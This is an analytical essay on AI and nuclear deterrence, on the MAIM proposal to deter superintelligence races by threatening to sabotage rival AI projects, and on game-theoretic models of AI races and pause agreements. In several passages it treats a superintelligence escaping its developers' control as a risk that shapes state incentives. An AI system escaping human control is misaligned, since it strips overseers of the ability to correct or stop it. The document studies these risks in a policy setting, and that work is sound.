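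Commanders want weapons that work and stay under their control. Horowitz says the difficulty of fully testing AI is a key obstacle to its adoption in the American military. In 2016, while the US Air Force was developing its B-21 bomber, the general in charge of its nuclear bombers and missiles said he wanted a crew on board, particularly for nuclear missions. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that AI for nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence, operations and office work. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wants the Pentagon to use AI to study how conflicts escalate, but he thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits (*AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, 2026).

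Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum, which pushes for quick deployment of new models, is evidence against relying on this caution. Horowitz foresaw such a conflict between cautious officers and governments that want to move fast. The memorandum covers military AI in general, and a department can rush AI into conventional forces while keeping it away from launch orders. But nuclear command relies on some of the same sensors as conventional forces, and Horowitz considers AI in those sensors inevitable. Military caution therefore protects better against AI launching missiles than against AI giving false information to the people who launch them.

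### Lin's test for particular uses

Horowitz tries to predict which states will take risks with AI. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, asks which uses are risky in the first place. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) rejects a single verdict on AI in nuclear forces. At one extreme, someone writing a report about missiles uses a word processor that completes words, and nobody minds. At the other, a machine decides to start a nuclear war, which nobody has seriously proposed. For everything in between, Lin offers six tests. A use is less risky if

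- its mistakes would do little harm
- companies already use AI for something similar
- people have time to review the output
- somebody can check the output against known facts
- the rest of the system can work without it
- a separate safeguard can contain its worst failures.

The more tests a use of AI passes, the better the case for it. The case is strong for predicting when a missile part will wear out and weak for choosing targets in real time, because nobody has time to review the choice. Choosing targets in peacetime is safer. Lin doesn't weight the tests because he thinks they measure things that cannot be compared, so two people can apply them honestly and still disagree about a use that passes four and fails two.

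Early warning shows why the tests are needed. Horowitz is fairly confident that software could learn to recognise a missile launch, since a launch is a distinct event. But in November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, and the computer reported an attack. Lin argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have made the same mistake, because a realistic tape supplies the same data as a real attack. Better recognition would not have helped, because somebody had to look for evidence that did not come from the sensors.

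For the same reason, he finds a promise to keep a human "in the loop" inadequate. If software does every step from analyzing the satellite image to making a confident recommendation, the president still makes the decision but has only that recommendation to base it on.

Lin also thinks the danger depends on a state's weapons. A state with missiles in fixed silos may feel it must fire them on warning or lose them. The same faulty software would do less harm to a state without such missiles, because it could wait out a false alarm. Lin relies on each state's own restraint because he doubts anyone could verify an agreement on nuclear AI. Such restraint can make a state's own systems safer, but it cannot stop a rival from using AI to hunt for its missiles.

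### Why AI may help the side that hides

Edward Geist responds to that threat by arguing that AI also helps the forces being hunted. His book *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023) disputes the idea that enough sensors and computing power will let an attacker see everything. That idea predates today's AI. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that by about 2025 it would be possible to find and target anything moving on the earth's surface. Lalwani and Winter-Levy still describe submarines and mobile missiles as very hard to find.

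Geist has two reasons for doubting that more data would solve the problem. Lin (2025) explains them for readers without a computing background in a review that shares the book's title, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. First, data can be false. An analyst needs some theory of which reports to ignore, and more reports of the same doubtful quality will not provide one. Second, the work of fitting data together can grow much faster than the data. If a search finds 30 objects, each of which may be a launcher or a decoy, an attacker has to work out which of more than a billion possible combinations is correct before the launchers move. Each additional object doubles the number of combinations.

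Lin qualifies this second point by noting that the mathematics concerns the worst case, and that ordinary cases may be much easier. Software can also find a nearly right answer, often with far less computing. These qualifications matter more in a conventional battle, where finding most of the enemy's tanks is very useful, than in a disarming strike, where a nearly right answer may mean that a submarine survives. The hiding side will also try to make the attacker's problem as hard as it can.

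The defender is well placed to develop countermeasures because it knows its own forces, can simulate attacks on them and can test tricks in private, while the attacker has to guess what those tricks will be. Bomber crews answered radar with jamming and low flying, and missile designers answered missile defences with decoys and multiple warheads. Geist thinks AI would be most useful to the defender in developing such countermeasures. Karadeniz's (2025) review, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes Geist's "fog-of-war machines" as systems that combine AI-made fakes, false signals and radar deception.

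Past success at hiding doesn't guarantee that the defender will always win. A poor state may not be able to afford good decoys, and a defender can't design a countermeasure to a detection method it doesn't know about.

Deception can also weaken deterrence. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, contrasts Geist's view with the view that superintelligence will make a disarming strike possible. She also stresses that deterrence needs clear threats and believable promises not to attack a rival that complies. The fog created by deception makes both harder to communicate. In Ellsberg's formula, fog keeps F high because a first strike would leave many weapons intact, but it may also raise p, a state's estimate of the chance that its rival will attack. Geist argues that AI could greatly affect stability even if retaliatory forces stay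 safe.

### Where the argument could fail

Leaders may misjudge how vulnerable their nuclear forces are. Horowitz recognises that leaders act on their perceptions, but the case for stability is strongest if those perceptions are roughly right. Winter-Levy notes that the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s to 1980s. Deterrence survived, and defenders of this view can credit the Soviet Union's many other weapons. Overestimating vulnerability is more worrying, since a state whose forces are safe may adopt launch on warning because it thinks they are not. States can reduce this error by testing their own forces, as Geist suggests, but those with the weakest second-strike forces may be the least able to do so.

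Secure retaliation also does not prevent accidents, as Horowitz accepts. RAND's *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (2018) warned that AI could make nuclear war more likely even without controlling a weapon. In Lin's example, a state lets AI attack satellites during a conventional war. If the enemy's nuclear forces also rely on those satellites, the enemy may think a nuclear attack is coming. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to the collection that includes Horowitz's article, goes further and doubts that the old assumptions about rationality and deterrence still hold. The claim that deterrence will hold is therefore best understood as applying to wars that leaders choose.

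Horowitz also considers only AI built for particular tasks, not AGI, which others think is the case that matters. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, ask whether AGI will break the framework that kept the superpowers from war, and Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead could break it. The arguments above about countermeasures assume that the defender has time to build them, and Lalwani concedes that very rapid progress in AI "could really change the calculus". She and Winter-Levy can still reply that the oceans would be just as large and that an attacker would still need to be almost certain of success. This makes a sudden collapse of deterrence unlikely on present knowledge, but nobody can rule out an unforeseen method.

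Fear of such a breakthrough could do damage even if the breakthrough never comes. A state that expects to lose its second-strike capability in five years has a reason to act while it still has it. Defenders of deterrence can answer that a nuclear attack on the state leading in AI would bring near-certain retaliation now to avoid a possible loss later. This answer is convincing as long as decision-makers think domination by a rival would be much less terrible than nuclear retaliation. But it applies only to nuclear war. A frightened state could instead build more warheads, keep its missiles ready to launch at shorter notice, or try to sabotage its rival's AI projects, all of which are far less likely to end in its own destruction.

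## The case for deterring a race to superintelligence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed building a system of deterrence on the urge to sabotage a rival's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models, when the paper came out. They call their system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could retaliate after a nuclear first strike.

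Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. This threat is meant to deter states from trying.

### Why a rival's project may look like a threat to survival

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it. An uncontrolled superintelligence may destroy everyone, while a rival that keeps control may dominate everyone else, as the Spanish conquerors dominated the Aztecs.

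In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to critics of the proposal by arguing that a state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could develop and field weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might undermine nuclear deterrence. They give this speed more weight than any particular weapon. They don't think promises of peaceful use would reassure anyone; Russia, for example, would not stake its survival on a promise from the United States.

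In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one state would get so far ahead. China was then only about six months behind the United States and could probably have stolen an American model if it wanted to. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a short lead could become a very large one once AI systems do AI research, an argument that advocates of racing also make. They call AI research that needs no human help an "intelligence recursion".

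The claim that the winner would dominate everyone also assumes that nuclear deterrence fails. If deterrence holds, Goldstein and Salib expect the loser of the race to give up proxy wars and influence over distant regions, but not its own territory. Nuclear deterrence does not protect against loss of control, because missile submarines do not deter an AI system that nobody commands. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even a state's allies to be alarmed if it attempted a recursion.

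### Whether the threat already exists

The threatened responses escalate in steps, from covert sabotage that degrades a rival's AI training to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating in steps gives the rival chances to back down and lets the state making the threats find out whether mild measures are enough.

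Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default, meaning that states are already in this position whether or not they adopt it as a policy. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands exist to spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology. Hendrycks and Khoja add that leading AI projects are easy targets because they need data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, most AI companies have lax security, and the best chips come through fragile supply chains.

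*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default. It cites precedents including the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. These cases show that states sabotage weapons programmes they fear. But those saboteurs did not face a large and secure nuclear arsenal, whereas the United States and China would if they attacked each other.

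There is less evidence that governments think they are living under MAIM. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) asks why nobody yet seems to be using threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, to stop AI progress. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* finds that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual competition in which wide use of AI matters as much as having the best model. Bessent's warning that nothing would matter if China won comes close to the premise of MAIM, but he concluded that the United States should win. A secret sabotage campaign would leave little public trace, but the threat of sabotage can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it.

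Hendrycks and colleagues do not think the default is safe as it stands. They want states to

- tell each other which projects would provoke sabotage, and keep clarifying this in talks
- make the ladder of responses clear in advance
- learn to tell dangerous projects from data centres that merely run consumer services
- build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would put fewer civilians at risk
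- avoid hardening AI projects in ways that a rival would see as a drastic escalation
- accept inspections and other transparency measures, so that they need not rely on spying alone.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

MAIM works by stopping an AI project before it succeeds, so Hendrycks and colleagues want projects to stay exposed to sabotage. This differs from nuclear deterrence, in which planners hide and protect their forces so that they can retaliate.

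| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat puts at risk | The attacker's cities | The rival's AI project, and on the highest rungs much else |
| When the threatening state acts | After an attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What triggers the response | Missiles or explosions, which sensors can detect | A judgement about how advanced and how dangerous a research project is |
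| Whether a state can repeat the response | Hardly, since one large exchange would ruin both sides | Yes, though the target may learn from each attempt |
| What has to stay vulnerable | Cities | AI projects |

Wildeford and Delaney also compare MAIM with MAD and conclude that it lacks most of what made MAD work, including a clear red line, visible attacks and near-certain retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. They say it doesn't depend on attribution either, because the risk of sabotage deters a state even if it would never learn who was responsible.

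Sabotage can stop a project even if it looks like an ordinary hardware fault. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to use early, mild sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, and the rival can't recognise the warning if it sees only a fault. It may also blame the wrong country. Sabotage meant as a warning has to be recognisable, which makes it harder for the victim's government to let it pass.

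One advantage of sabotage is that a state can repeat it. A nuclear threat is hard to believe partly because carrying it out would be suicidal, but a state can carry out small acts of sabotage to show that its threat is serious. MIRI's essay describes where this may lead, drawing on two series of war games about advanced AI in which the American and Chinese sides often covertly sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides kept making progress, but more slowly, and the essay's author had not yet seen even unrestricted attacks halt AI development. The essay notes that this is a limited sample, and the results of games also reflect what their designers and players believe.

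### How likely sabotage must be to succeed

A short calculation shows how much MAIM demands. The numbers are only illustrative and come from none of the authors discussed here. Let V be what a covert project is worth to a state if it succeeds, and C what the state loses if a rival stops it, compared with never having tried. Let q be the chance that the rival detects the project in time and stops it. Trying then brings (1 − q)V − qC on average, and not trying brings 0. A state that looks only at the average will hold back when

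q > V/(V + C)

With V = 10 and C = 1, q has to exceed 0.91. If a rival has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the project in time and a 90 per cent chance of stopping it once detected, q is only 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The project would be worth about 2 on average, so the state would go ahead.

At q = 0.72, the rival could still deter by raising C above about 3.9, nearly four times the original figure. Losing the project accounts for only 1 of that, so the rest would have to come from punishment, such as attacks on other targets. MIRI warns of this in its essay. Denial tends to be more stable than punishment, and if sabotage can only delay a project, a state that wants to deter has to threaten broader punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

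Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected in 2025, in effect, that C is zero. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that giving up an AI programme leaves a state essentially as badly off as having a rival destroy it, since the programme is gone in both cases. If so, the threshold is 1, and the threat would deter only if detection and destruction were certain. This probably goes too far, because a state that holds back from superintelligence saves the money it would have spent and can keep its ordinary AI industry, which an attack might damage, though C may well be small.

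The threshold also rises with V, from 0.91 when success is worth 10 to 0.99 when it is worth 100. This complicates Hendrycks and colleagues' argument, because the enormous power that makes a rival's project worth sabotaging also makes it worth attempting despite the threat.

The possibility of losing control strengthens the case for deterrence. Suppose leaders think there is a 15 per cent chance that their own system will escape control, and count that as a loss of 50. The project is then worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 50, or 1, and the threshold falls to 0.5. A rival with q = 0.72 would deter them. Leaders may also avoid gambles that look good on average. MIRI accepts in its essay that a high chance of losing a huge investment, or of starting a war, could deter a cautious government.

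The formula assumes that a stopped project stays stopped, and MIRI's essay gives reasons to doubt this. Developers can restart training from a saved copy, and attackers struggle to reach hardware spread over many sites. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. If a state can make five independent attempts and its rival stops each with probability 0.91, the chance that the rival fails to stop at least one is still 38 per cent.

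Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A state that races anyway has to spend money on protection instead of research, and it has a reason to choose less risky methods. They also don't believe that a state expecting a robust response would race at all costs. Slowing a rival is a more modest and more plausible aim than deterring it, but it means that both states keep racing while attacking each other.

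### Whether rivals can see the danger coming

Detecting a project in time may be the hardest part. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, says that Hendrycks and colleagues rely too much on chips, computing power and data centres because these are the easiest to watch. Progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data. DeepSeek's developers partly credited better algorithms for the model that surprised American officials in January 2025.

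Spies would also have to follow many laboratories at once, including at least a dozen in the United States, and might have little time to notice a breakthrough. Chinese companies publish many of their models, which helps American analysts, but Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate than American ones. A state might also understate its progress to avoid sabotage. And a spy who learns how far a rival has progressed can usually steal some of its work, so the monitoring that MAIM needs could speed up the race.

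Overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI progress is dangerous. In one of Arnold's examples, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud-computing service. If the United States sabotages the project, it starts a conflict without cause. But if it waits and China really is surging ahead, then on MAIM's assumptions it may never get another chance to intervene.

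Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict but blame the race, arguing that states would misread each other, and might attack, even if nobody had proposed MAIM. This reply depends on their claim that states would resort to sabotage anyway. If they would, rules and warnings should make sabotage safer, but if they would otherwise only worry, spy and build, announcing a policy of sabotage makes the consequences of each mistake worse. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that researchers differ dramatically on how likely preventive conflict is, and place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme.

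### Where to draw the line

A threat deters best if the rival knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja name an intelligence recursion as one red line, meaning a huge fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human involvement. They think this would clearly justify disruption.

This line is hard to use because research is automated gradually and AI skills are general. A rival that automates a little more each month never gives its opponent an obvious moment to act, which Wildeford and Delaney call a salami-slicing problem. A model built for programming will probably be good at AI research too. Its developers may not know how good until after they have trained it, and a foreign government would know less than they do.

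The critics also disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about how long a recursion would take. According to MIRI's essay, it might run too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give it months to years. Nobody has observed a recursion, so neither estimate has been tested, but a policy that works only if a recursion is slow leaves little room for error. The essay's preferred line comes much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Spies and inspectors could watch those more easily, but this line would delay some of the benefits of AI.

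Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need precise lines. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Laws also control behaviour with vague words such as "reasonable", but this comparison is weak because a court can settle what "reasonable" meant, and rival states have no such court.

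The cyberattack example may also count against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 version of the same American policy to argue that China might not dare to attack a data centre in the United States. If vague nuclear threats prevent serious cyberattacks, they may also prevent the sabotage that MAIM relies on. A state might avoid provoking a nuclear response by interfering quietly with a training run, but that might not be enough to stop the project.

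### Whether sabotage would lead to war

Mazarr repeats and extends the doubts he raised with Rehman and Mueller in 2025. He thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that a saboteur only needs to disrupt the most advanced project, which for now depends on a few very large sites. That answer gets weaker if developers learn to spread training over many sites.

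Mazarr's greater worry is what he and his colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other with near-paranoia. Another illustrative calculation supports him. Suppose a state counts domination by its rival as a loss of 100, expects the consequences of an attack to be a loss of 10, and thinks an attack would have a 90 per cent chance of working. On average, it gains by attacking whenever it believes there is more than an 11 per cent chance (10/90) that the rival's project is a real bid for dominance, so it could have reason to attack a project that it thinks has nearly an eight in nine chance of being innocent.

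Arnold fears the kind of spiral that Schelling studied. The danger is less direct than in the nuclear case. Destroying a rival's missiles in their silos protects the attacker from those missiles, but data centres are mainly targets rather than weapons, so destroying a rival's does not stop it from sabotaging one's own. The pressure to move first arises instead because, as Mazarr points out, a state that builds superintelligence before its rival strikes may be able to block the strike. A state that expects sabotage therefore has a reason to hurry.

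The RAND authors also called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this mistakes self-defence for aggression, since the state seeking total dominance upsets the balance. But a government that believes it is building AI for defence, or for its economy, will not see itself as that state. Hendrycks and Khoja, for example, would take it as confirmation that a rival is belligerent if it hardened its projects and refused talks. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure so that nobody is tempted to attack it. If one country hardened its infrastructure on Mazarr's advice and its rival followed Hendrycks and Khoja, the hardening could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

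Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer MAIM to racing because mutual deterrence slows both sides down. But they warn that if better security makes covert sabotage and cyberattacks impractical, the threat will rest on missile attacks alone, a situation they call dangerously unstable. Companies will probably improve their security anyway, if only to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing their models. So MAIM may be safest while AI projects are still poorly protected, and grow more dangerous as they approach superintelligence.

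### Later models and alternatives

Two formal models help to show what MAIM would have to change. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares an AGI race with a nuclear standoff. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of making the attack. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

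(I + (1 − π)D)/π

With I = 1 and D = 100, the prize must exceed about 12 if the strike has a 90 per cent chance of working, and 910 if it has a 10 per cent chance. More destructive weapons raise this threshold further. In the model's AGI race, the cost of a disaster doesn't affect the decision to go first, because waiting doesn't make the disaster less likely when a rival may cause it anyway. MAIM is meant to add a loss that a state suffers only if it races.

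*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) looks for conditions in which states would stop racing without the threat of sabotage. It models two states that can only race or pause, and calculates the levels of cost at which pausing is in a state's own interest. The size of the lead matters because the leading state can pause from a position of strength, while the trailing state is tempted to cut corners. If both governments feared losing control of AI enough to pause, sabotage would matter mainly as insurance against cheating.

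Researchers at RAND have moved towards protection instead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled military threats, however the race goes. Mazarr would also have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, with no single moment that would justify a strike. If recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into a decisive one within months, his plan would leave the trailing state with little to rely on except its resilience and nuclear weapons.

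Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as a stopgap for some years, until states can build a system they can verify. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt to development without some way to detect and stop violations, and they expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards inspections. MIRI argues in its essay that this is circular, because a state needs to see a rival's project before it can credibly threaten it, yet the threat is supposed to make the project visible. Spying could provide a first, partial view, so the plan is not entirely circular. But as Wildeford and Delaney point out, a government that gives in to such a threat may look at home as if it has surrendered to blackmail. Sabotage is therefore easier to imagine as a penalty for breaking limits that both sides have accepted than as a way to make a rival accept them.

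## The case for positive-sum commitments

Rivals can accept limits without trusting each other. In 1961, Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin defined arms control as cooperation between potential enemies. Gan (2026) recalls this definition in *Agreements Have a Clock*, which asks how long two rival powers could keep an agreement to pause AI development. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) also draw on Schelling in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. One side's loss in war does not always equal the other's gain, so war is not a zero-sum game. Even adversaries can find outcomes that are better for both, such as avoiding a war that neither wants.

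A positive-sum commitment is an agreement between rivals that leaves each better off than unrestrained competition would, provided the others keep it. Much of the disagreement is about whether they will. An agreement can benefit every side and still collapse because each does better by breaking it.

### When a promise is enough

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to hold back from some use of AI or to race ahead with it, without knowing what the other will do. In the tables below, A's payoff comes first and B's second. In an assurance game, both states like mutual restraint best:

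| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here, a state that races alone does worse than if both held back, perhaps because a hurried system could cause an accident that hurts its owner too. The same was true in the earlier example, where every racer added to a shared risk of losing control of AI. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 4q to A on average and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), so A should hold back whenever q is above 0.5. Neither state gains by cheating a partner that keeps its word, so the deal can fail only if a state doubts that its partner will hold back, and information can remove that doubt.

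A bare promise is weak evidence that a state will hold back. A state that meant to race would make the same promise, because its payoff would rise from 1 to 3 if its rival held back. A state can show restraint more convincingly by doing something a racing state would be reluctant to do, such as letting foreign observers see which systems a unit has in the field.

The prisoner's dilemma, the game behind the case for racing, looks like this:

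| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here information alone cannot help, because each state would race even if it were certain that the other was holding back.

Restraint becomes possible if the states face the same choice repeatedly. Each can hold back for as long as it sees the other holding back, and race for good once it catches the other racing. Suppose cheating goes unseen for k rounds, where a round might be a year or the time between two inspections. The cheater gets 4 instead of 3 in each of those rounds, and 1 instead of 3 in every round afterwards. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value of a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. Averaged over all rounds, with later ones counting for less, cheating brings 4(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏ and honesty brings 3. Restraint holds only if honesty is worth at least as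 much, which means that

δᵏ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3

For states to keep the agreement, the discount factor must be at least 0.33 if each state discovers cheating after one round, 0.80 if discovery takes five rounds, and 0.90 if it takes ten. Even quite short-sighted governments would meet the first threshold. A government that expects to lose office soon, or that thinks the technology will soon be decisive, may not value the future enough to meet the higher thresholds.

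The threshold also depends on how bad a race would be, because the threat of returning to one is a weaker deterrent when states mind racing less. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's version of the game, mutual racing is worth 2 to each state instead of 1. The right-hand side then rises to 1/2, and a five-round delay requires a discount factor of 0.87.

The calculation rests on two assumptions that favour agreements. The first is that nobody mistakes honest behaviour for cheating, although a single false accusation would start a permanent race. The second is that a cheater cannot win outright before its rival finds out. If five hidden rounds could produce a decisive advantage, the victim could not punish the cheater, and concern for the future would no longer deter a state tempted to cheat. Drones and targeting software seem unlikely to produce such an advantage that quickly, but AI that designs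 its own successors more plausibly could, so limits on frontier AI need much faster detection than most other agreements.

The same two states may face different strategic games on different issues. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests how language models act in strategic dilemmas, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as an assurance game. If that is roughly right, rivals could settle some safety questions by exchanging information, but would need inspections before they gave up a capability. They also have to guess each other's preferences, so a state willing to hold back may race because it wrongly believes its rival wants to be the only one racing.

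### How a lead and enmity affect safety

States that race to build AI also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

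A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If enmity is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on two things. Let Δ be its lead in capability over the team in second place, and s its level of safety. To overtake, the second team would have to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s. The second team therefore stays behind as long as

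s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), that is, s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this result.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The second team would get 0.2 whether it overtook the leader or stayed behind, so it has no reason to overtake. If enmity falls to 0.25, safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent. Doubling the lead to 0.4 while enmity stays at 0.5 would have the same effect.

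Both advocates of superiority, who favour a larger lead, and advocates of commitments, who favour less enmity, can therefore cite the model. But efforts to widen a lead may also increase enmity. Suppose a state starts with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.25. If export controls raise the lead to 0.3 but also raise enmity to 0.5, safety drops from 0.8 to 0.6. The model does not specify how much widening the lead increases enmity, so it cannot settle the argument.

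Enmity in this model measures how much a team would lose if a rival succeeded, not how much it hates that rival. A state could reduce a rival's enmity by making its own victory less threatening. Armstrong and colleagues suggest joint projects, shared technology and agreement on common aims. A promise to share the benefits of AI would also help, but only if the other side believed it, and the designers of MAIM think that states such as Russia never would.

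Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can be dangerous. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams whose capabilities may each lie anywhere between 0 and 1:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know its own capability has no particular reason to take risks with safety. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones cut safety to compensate. If they also know their rivals' capabilities, teams that are far apart in capability feel less pressure to cut safety, but closely matched teams cut it to stay ahead.

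This finding complicates the case for more transparency, which advocates of commitments usually want. The two results are compatible, though, because they concern different kinds of information. To keep an agreement going, a state has to know whether its rival is doing something forbidden. It doesn't have to know how good the rival's permitted systems are, and in a close race both states may be better off not knowing.

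### What later models change

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the competitor with the highest score always wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck by adding a parameter for how decisive the race is. A state that is 0.2 ahead in performance wins about 55 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 1, and about 98 per cent when it is 20.

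In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, more decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety greatly improves the chance of winning. The race is safer when everyone knows everyone's capability than when each state knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive. If a narrow lead guarantees nothing, there is less risk in close rivals finding out how close they are, and the benefit of discovering a wide gap remains. Their historical example is the atomic bomb. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

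They also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, and find that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more to the outcome. This version fits military AI better than the original model, because a state that is well behind can still start a war with a faulty warning system.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which each state can deploy a risky technology now or first learn to use it more safely. The lagging state holds off until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. If the rivals are very hostile and the lagging state is close behind, it cuts corners on safety for a chance of winning. Closing the gap would then reduce the danger to both, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model a lead always makes the race safer.

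Their other main result is that making a technology safer can tempt states to use a more powerful version they would otherwise have avoided, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. This can cancel or even reverse the benefit. An agreement to share safety methods could therefore fail if it does nothing about what states deploy, so rivals would do better to combine shared safety work with limits on use.

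None of these models is based on data, and each depends on choices that its designers could have made differently. But more enmity never makes the race safer in any of them, and it usually makes the race more dangerous. Their results differ on whether a lead is good for safety.

### How long a pause could last

Technology keeps changing while states hold back, unlike in a simple repeated game, where every round is the same. Gan models an agreement between a leader and a follower to pause frontier AI development. In the model, the follower is six months behind, and spillovers from the leader account for about 81 per cent of its initial progress. If the leader alone stopped, the follower would have less and less to copy as it got closer, and would take 12 months to catch up.

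Both sides can keep adding computing power during a mutual pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a follower that secretly restarts will catch up with the leader. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months if the follower restarts at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it restarts after two years. The leader then has less time to notice and respond, which requires better and more expensive monitoring. Once the pause has lasted about 19 months, deterring a secret restart costs more than the states gain from the agreement.

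If both sides do matching safety research and can confirm it, the agreement in the example is worth keeping for longer, about 25 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement is worth keeping for about 32 months, but if monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement is not worth starting. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, has proposed a pause between the United States and China from 2035 to 2040. On these numbers, even halving the cost of monitoring would make the agreement worth keeping for only about half that time.

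Advocates of superiority can also draw on Gan's model. In the model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. American limits on China's access to chips could therefore make a pause easier to enforce. But the deal would be less attractive to China because it would have to accept its disadvantage in chips.

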